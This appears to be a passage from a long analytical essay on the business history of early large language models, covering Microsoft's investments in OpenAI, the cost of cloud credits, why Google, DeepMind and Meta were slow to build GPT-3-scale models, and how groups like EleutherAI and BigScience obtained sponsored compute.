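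Scott's main example was BERT-large, Google's language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft could copy the design, but its infrastructure was so poor that training took about six months. Google had BERT at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott noted that Google Search had just gained ten percentage points on a measure of question answering, and that Gmail's automatic completion was getting "scarily good". He wrote in the email that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella replied the same day that this was why he wanted to do the deal, and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer.

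The email probably overstates the gap. Scott was making a case to Gates, who wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Eight months later, Microsoft published Turing-NLG, which had fifty times as many parameters as BERT-large and was the largest dense model until GPT-3. Scott's email may have contributed to this progress, since Nadella also promised in his reply to make the infrastructure teams "execute". But Microsoft closed the gap in model size much faster than the email's "multiple years" suggests.

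Microsoft reversed its decision because language models could improve its search, email and office software, whereas the technology OpenAI had offered in 2017 played games. Nadella also gave this reason in his deposition, saying that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Access to capital does not explain the reversal, because Microsoft could have afforded the investment at either date. Access to OpenAI's technology does not explain it either, because Altman had already offered that in 2017.

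OpenAI also had a new offer for investors, a capped share of future profits. Scott testified that he learned of it in 2018 over dinner with Altman, who was raising $500 million. Scott also heard that Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing, according to GeekWire.

The decision had also moved from individual divisions to the company's leadership, and the deal went through only once no single division had to carry the loss. In 2017 and 2018, Azure and Xbox had each considered whether their own budgets could bear it. In June 2019, Scott and Hood asked the board for $1 billion on behalf of the whole company.

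### The terms of the three investments

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $1 billion | up to $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Equivalent in days of Microsoft's profit | 9 | 16 | 50 |
| OpenAI's best-known language system | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |

The second row uses Microsoft's reported net income for its last full financial year before each deal, which was $39 billion, $44 billion and $73 billion.

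In return for its first $1 billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial licence to its technology, with an option to invest a second billion. Fortune (2019) reported that the two companies would also develop supercomputers together. Major decisions, such as a change of legal structure, needed the approval of investors holding a majority of the capital. Microsoft had a veto because it had put in 85% of the capital. By that percentage, all the other investors together had contributed only about $176 million, roughly a third of what Altman had been trying to raise.

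In September 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, although OpenAI could still sell access to the model. While negotiating the 2021 investment, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies did not disclose that investment until January 2023.

The 2023 deal set out how Microsoft would get its money back. According to documents seen by Fortune (2023), a group of early investors would first recover their money. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own investment. After that, it would hold a 49% stake, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2023). Semafor reported that Microsoft later told regulators it owned no part of OpenAI and had only a claim on capped profits. Microsoft also earned revenue from OpenAI's use of Azure and could build OpenAI's models into its own products.

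### What a cloud credit costs

Microsoft has not published how much of the $13 billion it paid in cash and how much in Azure credits. The split matters because a credit costs a cloud company less than its face value. The list price of computing time includes a profit margin, and an otherwise idle machine costs little extra to run.

The 2016 deal shows by how much. OpenAI paid $10 million, and Microsoft expected to lose $15 million, so it must have expected to spend $25 million on supplying computing with a list price of $60 million:

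cost per dollar of credit = (10 + 15) ÷ 60 = about $0.42

The discount was worth $50 million to OpenAI at list prices and cost Microsoft less than a third of that. The projected loss of $150 million on Altman's $300 million request implies a cost of at least 50 cents per dollar requested.

If OpenAI had spent all of the first $1 billion on Azure at list prices, supplying the computing would have cost Microsoft about $420 million at the 2016 rate. The real figure was probably higher, because large customers seldom pay list prices. At half the list price, each dollar OpenAI spends buys twice as much computing, which costs Microsoft 84 cents to supply. The cost also rises when chips are scarce, because the GPUs OpenAI uses are then unavailable to paying customers or Microsoft's own researchers.

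Because Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud, OpenAI had to spend its computing budget at Microsoft whether the investment came as cash or credits. Only the money for salaries and other expenses went elsewhere. The payments counted as Azure revenue, but in the early years Microsoft was largely getting its own money back. It made a real gain only once revenue from OpenAI's customers was funding the payments. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's acquisitions and investments, testified that direct revenue from the partnership had reached about $9.5 billion by March 2025, less than the $13 billion Microsoft had committed.

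Part of Microsoft's first investment went into a supercomputer, which the two companies built within six months of the deal and OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In May 2020, Microsoft announced that the machine had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores, and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known computers in the world. Cottier and colleagues estimate a cost of $24,000 per V100 GPU, which would put the hardware at about $240 million. At the GPU speed Lambda assumed, the full machine could have trained GPT-3 in 13 days.

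If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would still have had the computer and could have rented it to somebody else. In their memo to the board, Scott and Hood also treated OpenAI's demands as a benefit in themselves. Azure lacked a customer with what Scott called a "frontier AI workload", from which it could learn what to build next. Google had such customers among its own researchers.

### Insurance against Google in 2019

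Nadella has since described the first investment as a gamble. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an interview in which he recalled Gates predicting, "you're going to burn this billion dollars." Nadella said that Microsoft had "a little bit of high risk tolerance" and that he had not expected a hundredfold return. His deposition confirms that Gates objected. But the investment equaled nine days of Microsoft's profit, and much of it would come back as payments for Azure, so Microsoft needed far less tolerance for loss than Khosla's firm did.

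The memo to the board reads more like a case for insurance. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. Building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Microsoft would lose up to $1 billion if language models proved unimportant, but Google's lead in them would then do it little harm. If they did matter, Microsoft would have a licence to some of the best.

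An investment of this kind can be worth making even if the investor expects no profit from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 5% chance Google's language models would cost Microsoft $40 billion in lost business, and that access to OpenAI's models would prevent half that loss. The expected saving would be 0.05 × $20 billion, or $1 billion, which would cover the investment even without any return from OpenAI.

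According to Channels TV's *Microsoft Boss To Testify On His Role In OpenAI's Founding*, Musk's lawyers drew a different conclusion from the 2018 emails and planned to argue that Microsoft had invested only once a profit seemed possible. Hood did consider profit. In an email of 14 July 2019, she wrote that OpenAI's profit cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", so it hardly limited anything, and that Microsoft would make its real money from Azure if OpenAI succeeded. She did not forecast in the email when that might happen, and no such forecast from 2019 is public.

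Microsoft seems to have invested in OpenAI in 2019 mainly as insurance, and secondarily to increase Azure's future revenue. The claim that backers expected little near-term return is true of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but less true of the deal as a whole, because Microsoft was also paying for what it expected to learn from the partnership right away.

### Profit and dependence in 2023

Microsoft wanted to see sales before it invested again. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI seems to have missed it badly. The documents seen by Fortune projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022 on costs of about $544.5 million, which leaves at most about $36 million for revenue. The target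 may have measured something else, such as signed contracts. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, while the companies were still negotiating, and soon more people wanted to use it than OpenAI could serve. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) reported that Microsoft announced the investment on 23 January 2023.

That month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo that put the return on the full $13 billion at $92 billion. This was the most Microsoft could receive if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, as Fortune reported from the deal documents in 2023. When the memo came out at the 2026 trial, headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) presented this ceiling as a goal. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives its contractual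 name, the "target redemption amount", and explains that it would grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in less than four years, so Microsoft could receive much more if it had to wait for its return.

Microsoft's return was capped at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. If it received either the full amount or nothing, it would need a 14% chance of success to break even on average, ignoring the wait for the money. Public accounts of the memo do not include a probability of success, so the return Microsoft expected cannot be determined from them.

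The deal documents show that Microsoft would have to wait for its share of the profits. To recover $13 billion from 75% of the profits, it needed OpenAI to make about $17 billion in profit, and OpenAI was projecting revenue of only $1 billion for 2024. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, repayment at the 2024 rate would have taken 17 years. Sales of Azure and of products built on OpenAI's models could bring in money much sooner.

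On 11 May 2026 Nadella told the court that the investment might have returned nothing. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, brought up the $92 billion, Nadella replied, "You should write '92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" The profit share could have been worth nothing, but a total loss is harder to imagine because Microsoft would still have had its licence, the data centres and a popular product to sell. Nadella said "negative" because Microsoft had spent heavily beyond the $13 billion. Wetter's testimony supports this, putting total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026.

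Nadella also called the decision to invest a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce machines. Microsoft could later give the chips back to its own researchers, but that would not make up for the years they had spent without them. The price of a credit does not include this loss.

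Nadella worried about this dependence in April 2022, when he emailed colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became Microsoft. Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI* explains that in the 1980s IBM had Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers but let Microsoft keep the rights and sell the software to other manufacturers. Microsoft then outgrew IBM. Nadella's email predates both ChatGPT and the lawsuit, which makes it more reliable than the testimony about zero returns. It also suggests that he expected OpenAI to succeed, since a failed supplier could not outgrow Microsoft.

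Microsoft's 2023 investment was mostly an ordinary attempt to make a profit, though few companies could have afforded to invest as much. GPT-3 and ChatGPT had removed much of the technical risk. Microsoft still faced the commercial risk that OpenAI would never earn enough, and it accepted a dependence on OpenAI that Nadella disliked. Insurance was a weaker motive than in 2019 because Microsoft already had licences to OpenAI's technology, but without investing more it might have lost its place as OpenAI's main partner.

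Both sides had reasons to slant the evidence. Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to breach a charitable trust, so Microsoft gained by presenting itself as a commercial investor that had taken a great risk. Musk's lawyers gained by making the profit look large and planned, and they chose many of the emails now public. Quartz reported Nadella's claim that the early discount was commercial from the start. This fits the emails well, since Zander was willing in 2017 to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense.

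The emails do not support Nadella's claim that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing". Khosla and Hoffman had invested before Microsoft, and Microsoft executives had worried in 2018 that OpenAI would go to Amazon. In October 2020 Altman told Musk that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". The message, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), suggests Altman thought other backers were available on worse terms.

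## Why Google, DeepMind and Meta did not go first

Google looked like the obvious company to build GPT-3. Its researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and it owned more accelerator chips than anyone else. Microsoft's technology chief thought in 2019 that Google was years ahead. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, recalls waking up stressed every day of the GPT-3 project because he thought Google would probably get there first.

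Cottier dates DeepMind's first model better than GPT-3, Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and Google's first, PaLM, to about 18 months after the paper. DeepMind was further behind than seven months, because OpenAI had held GPT-3 back for some months before publishing. The 18-month gap overstates how long Google took to match OpenAI's spending, because PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute, and by September 2021 Google already had LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Cottier considers comparable to GPT-3 in compute but probably worse.

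Cottier thinks Google did not go first because its researchers found larger language models relatively uninteresting. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told him that the company clearly had the resources to build a model comparable to GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it was "unclear to me whether it would have been a priority". Cottier thinks OpenAI was paying the most attention to scaling language models, followed by DeepMind and then Google. His explanation is close to Branwen's view that Google lacked conviction, but it rests largely on one former engineer's account and on the order in which the models appeared.

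### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier also estimated when a model like GPT-3 would have appeared if the field had kept to its usual pace. His answer is 11 months later than it did, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. It is a weighted average of three estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the trend in training compute reaches GPT-3's level | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
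| When the trend reaches a tenth of GPT-3's level | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The trend line describes typical AI systems. GPT-3 was the largest language model of its day, and the largest model is always ahead of the trend, so the first estimate is bound to be too late. The second estimate allows for this. Language models with about ten times the trend's compute were common, so Cottier looked for the date when a model of GPT-3's size would have used about ten times the trend's compute. The third estimate comes from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who said GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year early.

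The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 10.9 months, and the first estimate accounts for 7.5 of them. Without that estimate, the weighted average of the other two puts GPT-3 about five months early. Cottier thinks the range should be wider, because the first two estimates use the same data. GPT-3 probably came early, but the evidence hardly supports a figure as definite as 11 months.

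Cottier concludes that OpenAI was able and willing to buy more compute than others, and that willingness was probably the key factor, especially compared with Google. Google was certainly able to buy as much compute as OpenAI. Its spending on other projects can show whether it feared losing the money or doubted the model, which Cottier's estimate cannot.

### What Google had already spent

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google published Meena, a chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that Google trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. Cottier uses an estimate of 1.1E23 FLOP for that training, about a third of GPT-3's compute and eleven times the trend at the time. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.8E23 FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and an assumed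 third of their full speed. Meena would have cost between $4 million and $7 million at the price per operation implied by Cottier's figure of $12 million for GPT-3's final run. Google probably paid less because it owned the chips.

Meena was one of several large bets at Google and DeepMind:

| System | Maker | Year | Purpose | Compute as a share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Google | 2016 | translation | 2% |
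| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | 2017 | the game of Go | from half to slightly over 100% |
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | the video game StarCraft II | 64% |
| T5-11B | Google | 2019 | general language tasks | 11% |
| Meena | Google | 2020 | conversation | 35–57% |
| GShard, largest version | Google | 2020 | translation | under 1% |

GNMT's 2% was more than 300 times the trend for language systems in 2016. The AlphaStar figure, also from the LessWrong post, is the total for twelve programs that DeepMind trained together, and it may be too high. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists no game-playing system above 1E23 FLOP after the AlphaGo programs of 2017. The next model of any kind that it lists at that scale is Meena.

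Google had a machine that could have trained GPT-3, and had already used it for 30 days to train one language model, Meena. At the speed the LessWrong post assumes, that machine could have done the computation to train GPT-3 in 51 days. On the lower estimate of Meena's compute, it would have needed 86 days. The machine had about 33,000 gigabytes of fast memory, and GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes.

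Google used its compute differently. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, a sixty-seventh of GPT-3's number, and was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Under OpenAI's scaling law, published the same month, most of that compute should have gone into a much larger model. GShard had 600 billion parameters, but it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so training it took less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Google's researchers were therefore interested in larger models and were looking for a way to train them with less compute.

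These actions are inconsistent with a fear of losing the money spent on a training run. Google used up to half as much compute as GPT-3 required on a chatbot it did not release, so the cost of the additional compute is a poor explanation for why it did not go first.

### Twenty colleagues

After OpenAI, Luan moved to Google and led its work on large language models for about a year. He blames Google's slowness on how Google Brain, one of the company's main AI research groups, allocated its chips. Under what staff called the Brain Credit Marketplace, every researcher held a credit that they could exchange for chips at a rate that varied with demand. One credit was not enough for a giant job, so anyone who wanted to run one had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work.

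If a project needs twenty particular people and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all twenty agree is about one in eight. The real odds were better, because the organiser could have tried somebody else after a refusal. But each colleague had to give up an experiment of their own for a model that would build somebody else's reputation.

Equal credits also meant that researchers who felt strongly about an idea got no more chips than those who didn't. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters in 2017. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs. OpenAI did something similar for Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that the project got 50% to 60% of the company's compute, though it gives no source for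 the figure. OpenAI's other researchers had to share the rest, so if GPT-3 had turned out to be useless, the company would have lost months of their work as well as the money spent on computing.

Luan has an obvious interest in saying that OpenAI won because it "took big swings" and focused, and he saw the credit market from the inside only after GPT-3. But two senior people at Google confirm much of his account. Shazeer told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2025), that everyone had one credit and that people could pool them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (2026) that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan. Dean once wrote a one-page memo calling it stupid to split chips and good people among several separate efforts, and the memo led to Gemini, Google's current family of models. The efforts he mentions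 include Chinchilla, from 2022, so the memo came well after GPT-3. But since Google had still not pooled its chips two years after GPT-3, it is unlikely to have been any better at doing so before.

Shazeer defends the credit system, although on Luan's account he was the person it held back. When managers hand out chips from the top, he argues, every group has a reason to report that its work is going wonderfully and that it needs more. Researchers who spend their own credits have a reason to drop an idea that isn't working. He grants that Gemini's mostly top-down allocation has brought more collaboration and less duplication, and he wants a mix of the two approaches. His view seems fair, since dividing compute among many researchers is a good way to look for new ideas but a bad way to find out what happens when one known idea is scaled up a hundred times.

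Google's credit market determined how many people had to believe in a large model before it could be trained, so it does not fit neatly under capital, tolerance for risk or belief. About twenty researchers had to agree, each of whom had something to lose by doing so, whereas a few leaders were enough at OpenAI. This explains how Google could employ the best-known advocate of huge models without building one. The requirement was not an absolute barrier, since Meena's team did get its 2,048 cores for a month.

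### What Google was afraid of

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up" after the transformer paper (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said Google underinvested, did not take the idea seriously enough, and did not necessarily put money into scaling the compute. He added that it was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

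Brin says in the same talk that Google had long invested heavily in computing, with its own chips and data centres on a scale that few could match. So the underinvestment he regrets lay in how Google used its machines rather than in a general shortage of them, which agrees with Luan. Brin was speaking eight years after the transformer paper, when the outcome was known. It is also fairly easy for a company that has since caught up to admit a mistake about computing.

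The fear he describes was about releasing a chatbot, and Dean told Patel much the same. Google judged chatbots by the standards of a search engine, which ideally gives the right answer every time, and the models often got facts wrong and sometimes gave offensive replies. Google employees were free to use Meena, and many chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. But *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) complains that no other research group could reproduce Meena's results, because Google had not released the code.

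Many people suspect that Google was also protecting its income from search. Arrow's argument about dominant companies predicts this hesitation, and the sums involved make the motive plausible. Google earned about $98 billion from search advertising in 2019, and losing 1% of that for a single year would have cost twenty times Cottier's estimate for all of GPT-3's compute. Neither Brin nor Dean mentions search revenue in explaining the delay, but this is weak evidence against the motive, since executives of a company with antitrust troubles would be unlikely to volunteer it. Dean does say that Google failed to see how useful chatbots would be for things people don't ask a search engine to do, such as writing a note to the vet. If he is right, Google's managers saw a chatbot mainly as a bad search engine, and would have had little reason to think it threatened their own.

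Fear of damaging a company's reputation or search income is a stronger reason not to release a model than not to train one. Google, for example, trained Meena but did not release it. Still, reluctance to release a model can discourage training, because an unreleased model earns nothing. In the hypothetical bet of $50 million for a 10% chance of $1 billion, the expected revenue is $100 million. If the company would release a successful model only half the time, that falls to $50 million and the expected gain disappears. Google could therefore have declined the bet because it was cautious about release, even if it was willing to risk losing $50 million.

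Google had two of the three factors. It had the capital, and its other projects show that it tolerated losses of this size. It lacked the third, belief in scaling among enough people at once, and its system for allocating chips gave no extra to the few who were sure. Its caution about releasing chatbots made the project less attractive, but that did not make it unwilling to lose the training cost.

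### DeepMind's expensive habits

DeepMind's accounts are the clearest evidence of Alphabet's tolerance for losses. DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019). In 2019 it lost £477 million ($649 million). Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) also reports that a Google subsidiary waived a £1.1 billion loan and that DeepMind's parent promised to keep funding it for at least another year.

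At that rate, DeepMind lost as much in about a week as GPT-3's final training run cost, and as much in about four weeks as all of GPT-3's compute cost. AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020) reports that DeepMind's administrative expenses rose by more than $200 million in 2019 alone. That increase is four times Cottier's cost estimate for GPT-3.

The reported loss understates what Alphabet was paying, because DeepMind's revenue of £266 million in 2019 came largely from research for its owner. Revenue and loss together come to about £740 million. Of this, £468 million went on staff and related costs, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020). Alphabet was not averse to financial risk, since it covered most of these costs year after year for a laboratory with little income from anyone else.

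DeepMind was also willing to pay for large training runs. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* estimates that the compute for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and GPT-3 cost in the low millions of dollars each. DeepMind had therefore done at least one training run for games, and possibly two, that cost about as much as GPT-3's before OpenAI trained GPT-3. But it had done much less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu or even Google, as Fortune (2021) noted when Gopher appeared.

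Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, gives two reasons why he doubted language models in Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*. The first was grounding. He thought words mean something to people because people have experienced the world directly, and a program that has only read about the world has no such experience. He now thinks language models pick up grounding from the people whose writing they learn from. The second was the variety of human life. He would once have called the number of possible human behaviours "semi-infinite", presumably far too many for any collection of text to cover.

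These doubts were about language as a source of intelligence, not about cost. He was recalling them years later, but DeepMind's spending at the time supports his account. It paid for scale in games, where a program can act and observe the results.

Not everyone at DeepMind shared the doubts. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who joined from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted models that could communicate with people and help them supervise other AI systems. GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". Work on Gopher was therefore already under way when the GPT-3 paper appeared, which helps explain how DeepMind finished the model only seven months later. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the work at both DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

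DeepMind had plenty of capital through Alphabet and more tolerance for loss than almost any other laboratory in the world, but until about the end of 2019 it did not believe that language was the thing to scale. Cottier allows that by then DeepMind's researchers may have seen the promise as clearly as OpenAI's did, and that OpenAI may simply have been more willing to bet on it. If so, DeepMind's lower willingness to bet explains only the last few months of its delay, and its lack of belief explains the years before.

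### Meta's long wait

Meta is the hardest of the three to explain because little of its reasoning is public. Cottier notes that Meta had finished OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, about four months before publishing it in May 2022. The project took 78 days, so Meta must have started around October 2021. By then AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with a tiny fraction of Meta's money, had already announced a model slightly larger than GPT-3.

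Money cannot have been the obstacle. Waiting cut the cost of compute by about $43 million on Cottier's central estimates, which was about half a day's profit for Facebook (now Meta), which made about $29 billion in profit in 2020. Free software made the engineering easier for those who waited, but Facebook's engineers could have written their own, as OpenAI's had.

Facebook was also interested in model size. In April 2020 it published BlenderBot, a chatbot whose largest version had 9.4 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Meena. But *A Roadmap for Big Model* describes its main contribution as its training data, a collection of high-quality conversations meant to teach particular skills. Facebook's researchers seem to have expected more from better training data than from a larger model. According to Big Technology, Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, was still saying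 in 2025 that AI needs further breakthroughs to reach human level. That view is consistent with a low opinion of scaling, but someone could hold it and still think a large language model worth having.

After GPT-3, Meta took 17 months to begin its own large model, longer than DeepMind, so doubt about scaling may not have been the only thing holding it back. Its researchers may still have been unconvinced, or they may have been convinced but seen no hurry, because Facebook had no search engine to defend and no cloud service through which to sell a model. When Meta did act, it aimed to copy GPT-3 and let other researchers study the copy, which gave it little reason to move early. The most likely missing factor is therefore again belief, this time in the value of owning such a model as much as in scaling itself. Meta spent readily once it had started, which supports this explanation. Rahman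 and colleagues found that by April 2024 it had released a dozen downloadable models trained on at least 1E23 FLOP.

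## Laboratories that depended on other people's money or computers

Google, DeepMind and Meta could each have paid for GPT-3 many times over. Many of the others who wanted to build such a model after 2020, including volunteers, university groups, start-ups and former OpenAI employees, could not afford to and needed a backer. If a shortage of capital held people back, skilled groups that believed in scaling but had no money should have stalled unless they found a sponsor.

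### Who managed to build one

Ben Cottier looked for every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to 1 September 2022. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of his project, defines such a model as a dense text-predicting model trained with at least 1E23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier also required enough training text to roughly follow the known scaling laws. He skipped models unlikely to reach the threshold, such as those with fewer than 20 billion parameters. He also asked Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, about attempts to copy GPT-3 that his search might have missed. Leahy named a Russian model and a Japanese one, both far too small to count.

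Thirteen models qualified. OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, and Microsoft with Nvidia made seven of them. The table lists the other six, followed by two well-known attempts that did not qualify.

| Model | Maker | Announced | Parameters | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClova | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | Naver |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | AI21, with venture capital |
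| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | apparently Inspur |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion | Baidu and a state-backed laboratory |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | mainly the French state |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion | Zhipu AI, a start-up |
| *PanGu-alpha* | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | Huawei and partners |
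| *GPT-NeoX-20B* | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave, a cloud company |

Cottier is 85% confident that no university, very small company, volunteer group or state laboratory built a publicly known GPT-3-like model alone. He thinks that in every case a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million took part. The evidence is thin for one of these companies, Zhipu AI. Cottier found no figures for its funds and inferred that it had $10 million from its ability to sponsor the training, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

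The list also seems to omit a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic described in December 2021. Training it on 400 billion tokens took about 1.2E23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Adding it would not change the pattern, because Anthropic had raised $124 million in May 2021.

### Money or skill

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He estimates that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% range 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as collecting the training text. But salaries understate how hard it was to find the right people. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that splitting a training run across many machines takes different skills from those of a doctoral student, and that universities struggle to hire engineers who have them.

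Cottier's cost formula implies that skill could also replace some of the money. He estimates that only the best three to seven laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total compute budget of $2 million. A team of about four people with two years' combined experience of billion-parameter models would have needed $10 million. The ranges are wide and overlap, at $0.5 million to $5 million for the top laboratories and $3 million to $30 million for the less experienced team.

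This makes Cottier's ranking less clear. If skill can cut the cost by 80%, as the central figures suggest, then a lack of skill explains part of the apparent shortage of capital.

### EleutherAI's free chips

Many laboratories without money relied on compute sponsorship, in which one organisation gives another free or subsidised computing. Cottier ranks it second among the things that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, after publicity about GPT-3 and ahead of free software. The sponsor takes on the financial risk, so in each case it matters what the sponsor stood to lose.

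EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat server with the goal of copying GPT-3 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). Most early members were software engineers and hobbyists, and all were unpaid. According to the paper, they "didn't actually expect to get very far". Leahy already had free TPUs from a Google research programme, left over from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. The free TPUs gave Google testers for its chips and published research that advertised them, but they were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size.

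CoreWeave, an American cloud company, then offered EleutherAI Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave planned to rent chips to people training large models but had no engineers who knew what those customers would need. EleutherAI would find out by training a model, which it could then give away. VentureBeat reported that the group was aiming for a model roughly the size of GPT-3 and expected CoreWeave and others to offer services that ran it.

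In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they believed the model was the largest dense language model anyone could download. The team had 96 GPUs, each of which sustained 117 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken 324 days, even with no interruptions. In its announcement, EleutherAI (2022) also mentioned months of shipping delays caused by the chip shortage.

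Cottier puts the model's training compute at 9.3E22 FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's. That may be too high, because EleutherAI says it stopped training after 400 billion tokens, which gives 4.8E22 FLOP, or 15%, by the 6ND approximation. At the list price in Cottier's A100 example, the final run would have cost about $330,000 to $660,000, but EleutherAI paid essentially nothing.

CoreWeave risked little because it was buying GPUs to rent out anyway, and it learned how to serve a new kind of customer. On the day EleutherAI announced the model, CoreWeave (2022) was advertising a service that ran it on CoreWeave's cloud. The arrangement helped CoreWeave promote its cloud, as Microsoft's 2016 discount for OpenAI had helped Microsoft.

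EleutherAI's members disagree about whether a lack of chips stopped it from matching GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the team was shorter of compute than of talent, and later estimated a 40% to 50% chance that it had enough talent to match GPT-3. Other members have objected that the group held back by choice. It had little choice in 2021, when it had only 96 GPUs. The objection is more convincing for late 2022, when Cottier thought EleutherAI could match GPT-3 by using DeepMind's more compute-efficient training method, provided it collected about a trillion tokens of text. Phang and colleagues also mention that unpaid volunteers lose interest or deliver their work late, a problem that free chips could not solve.

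### A French supercomputer

BLOOM got further, with several times as much sponsorship. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the BigScience project with two French public computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. The team trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The paper *BLOOM* (2022) also acknowledges storage and development computing from Hugging Face, and help with evaluation from CoreWeave and EleutherAI. The model's documentation, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the contributors' own organisations among the funders.

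BLOOM needed scarce engineers as well as public money. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, apparently the lead contributor, told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on the model's design but probably only three on engineering. Hugging Face had raised about $40 million in 2021 and could pay such engineers. Cottier therefore credits BLOOM mostly to the French agencies and Hugging Face together.

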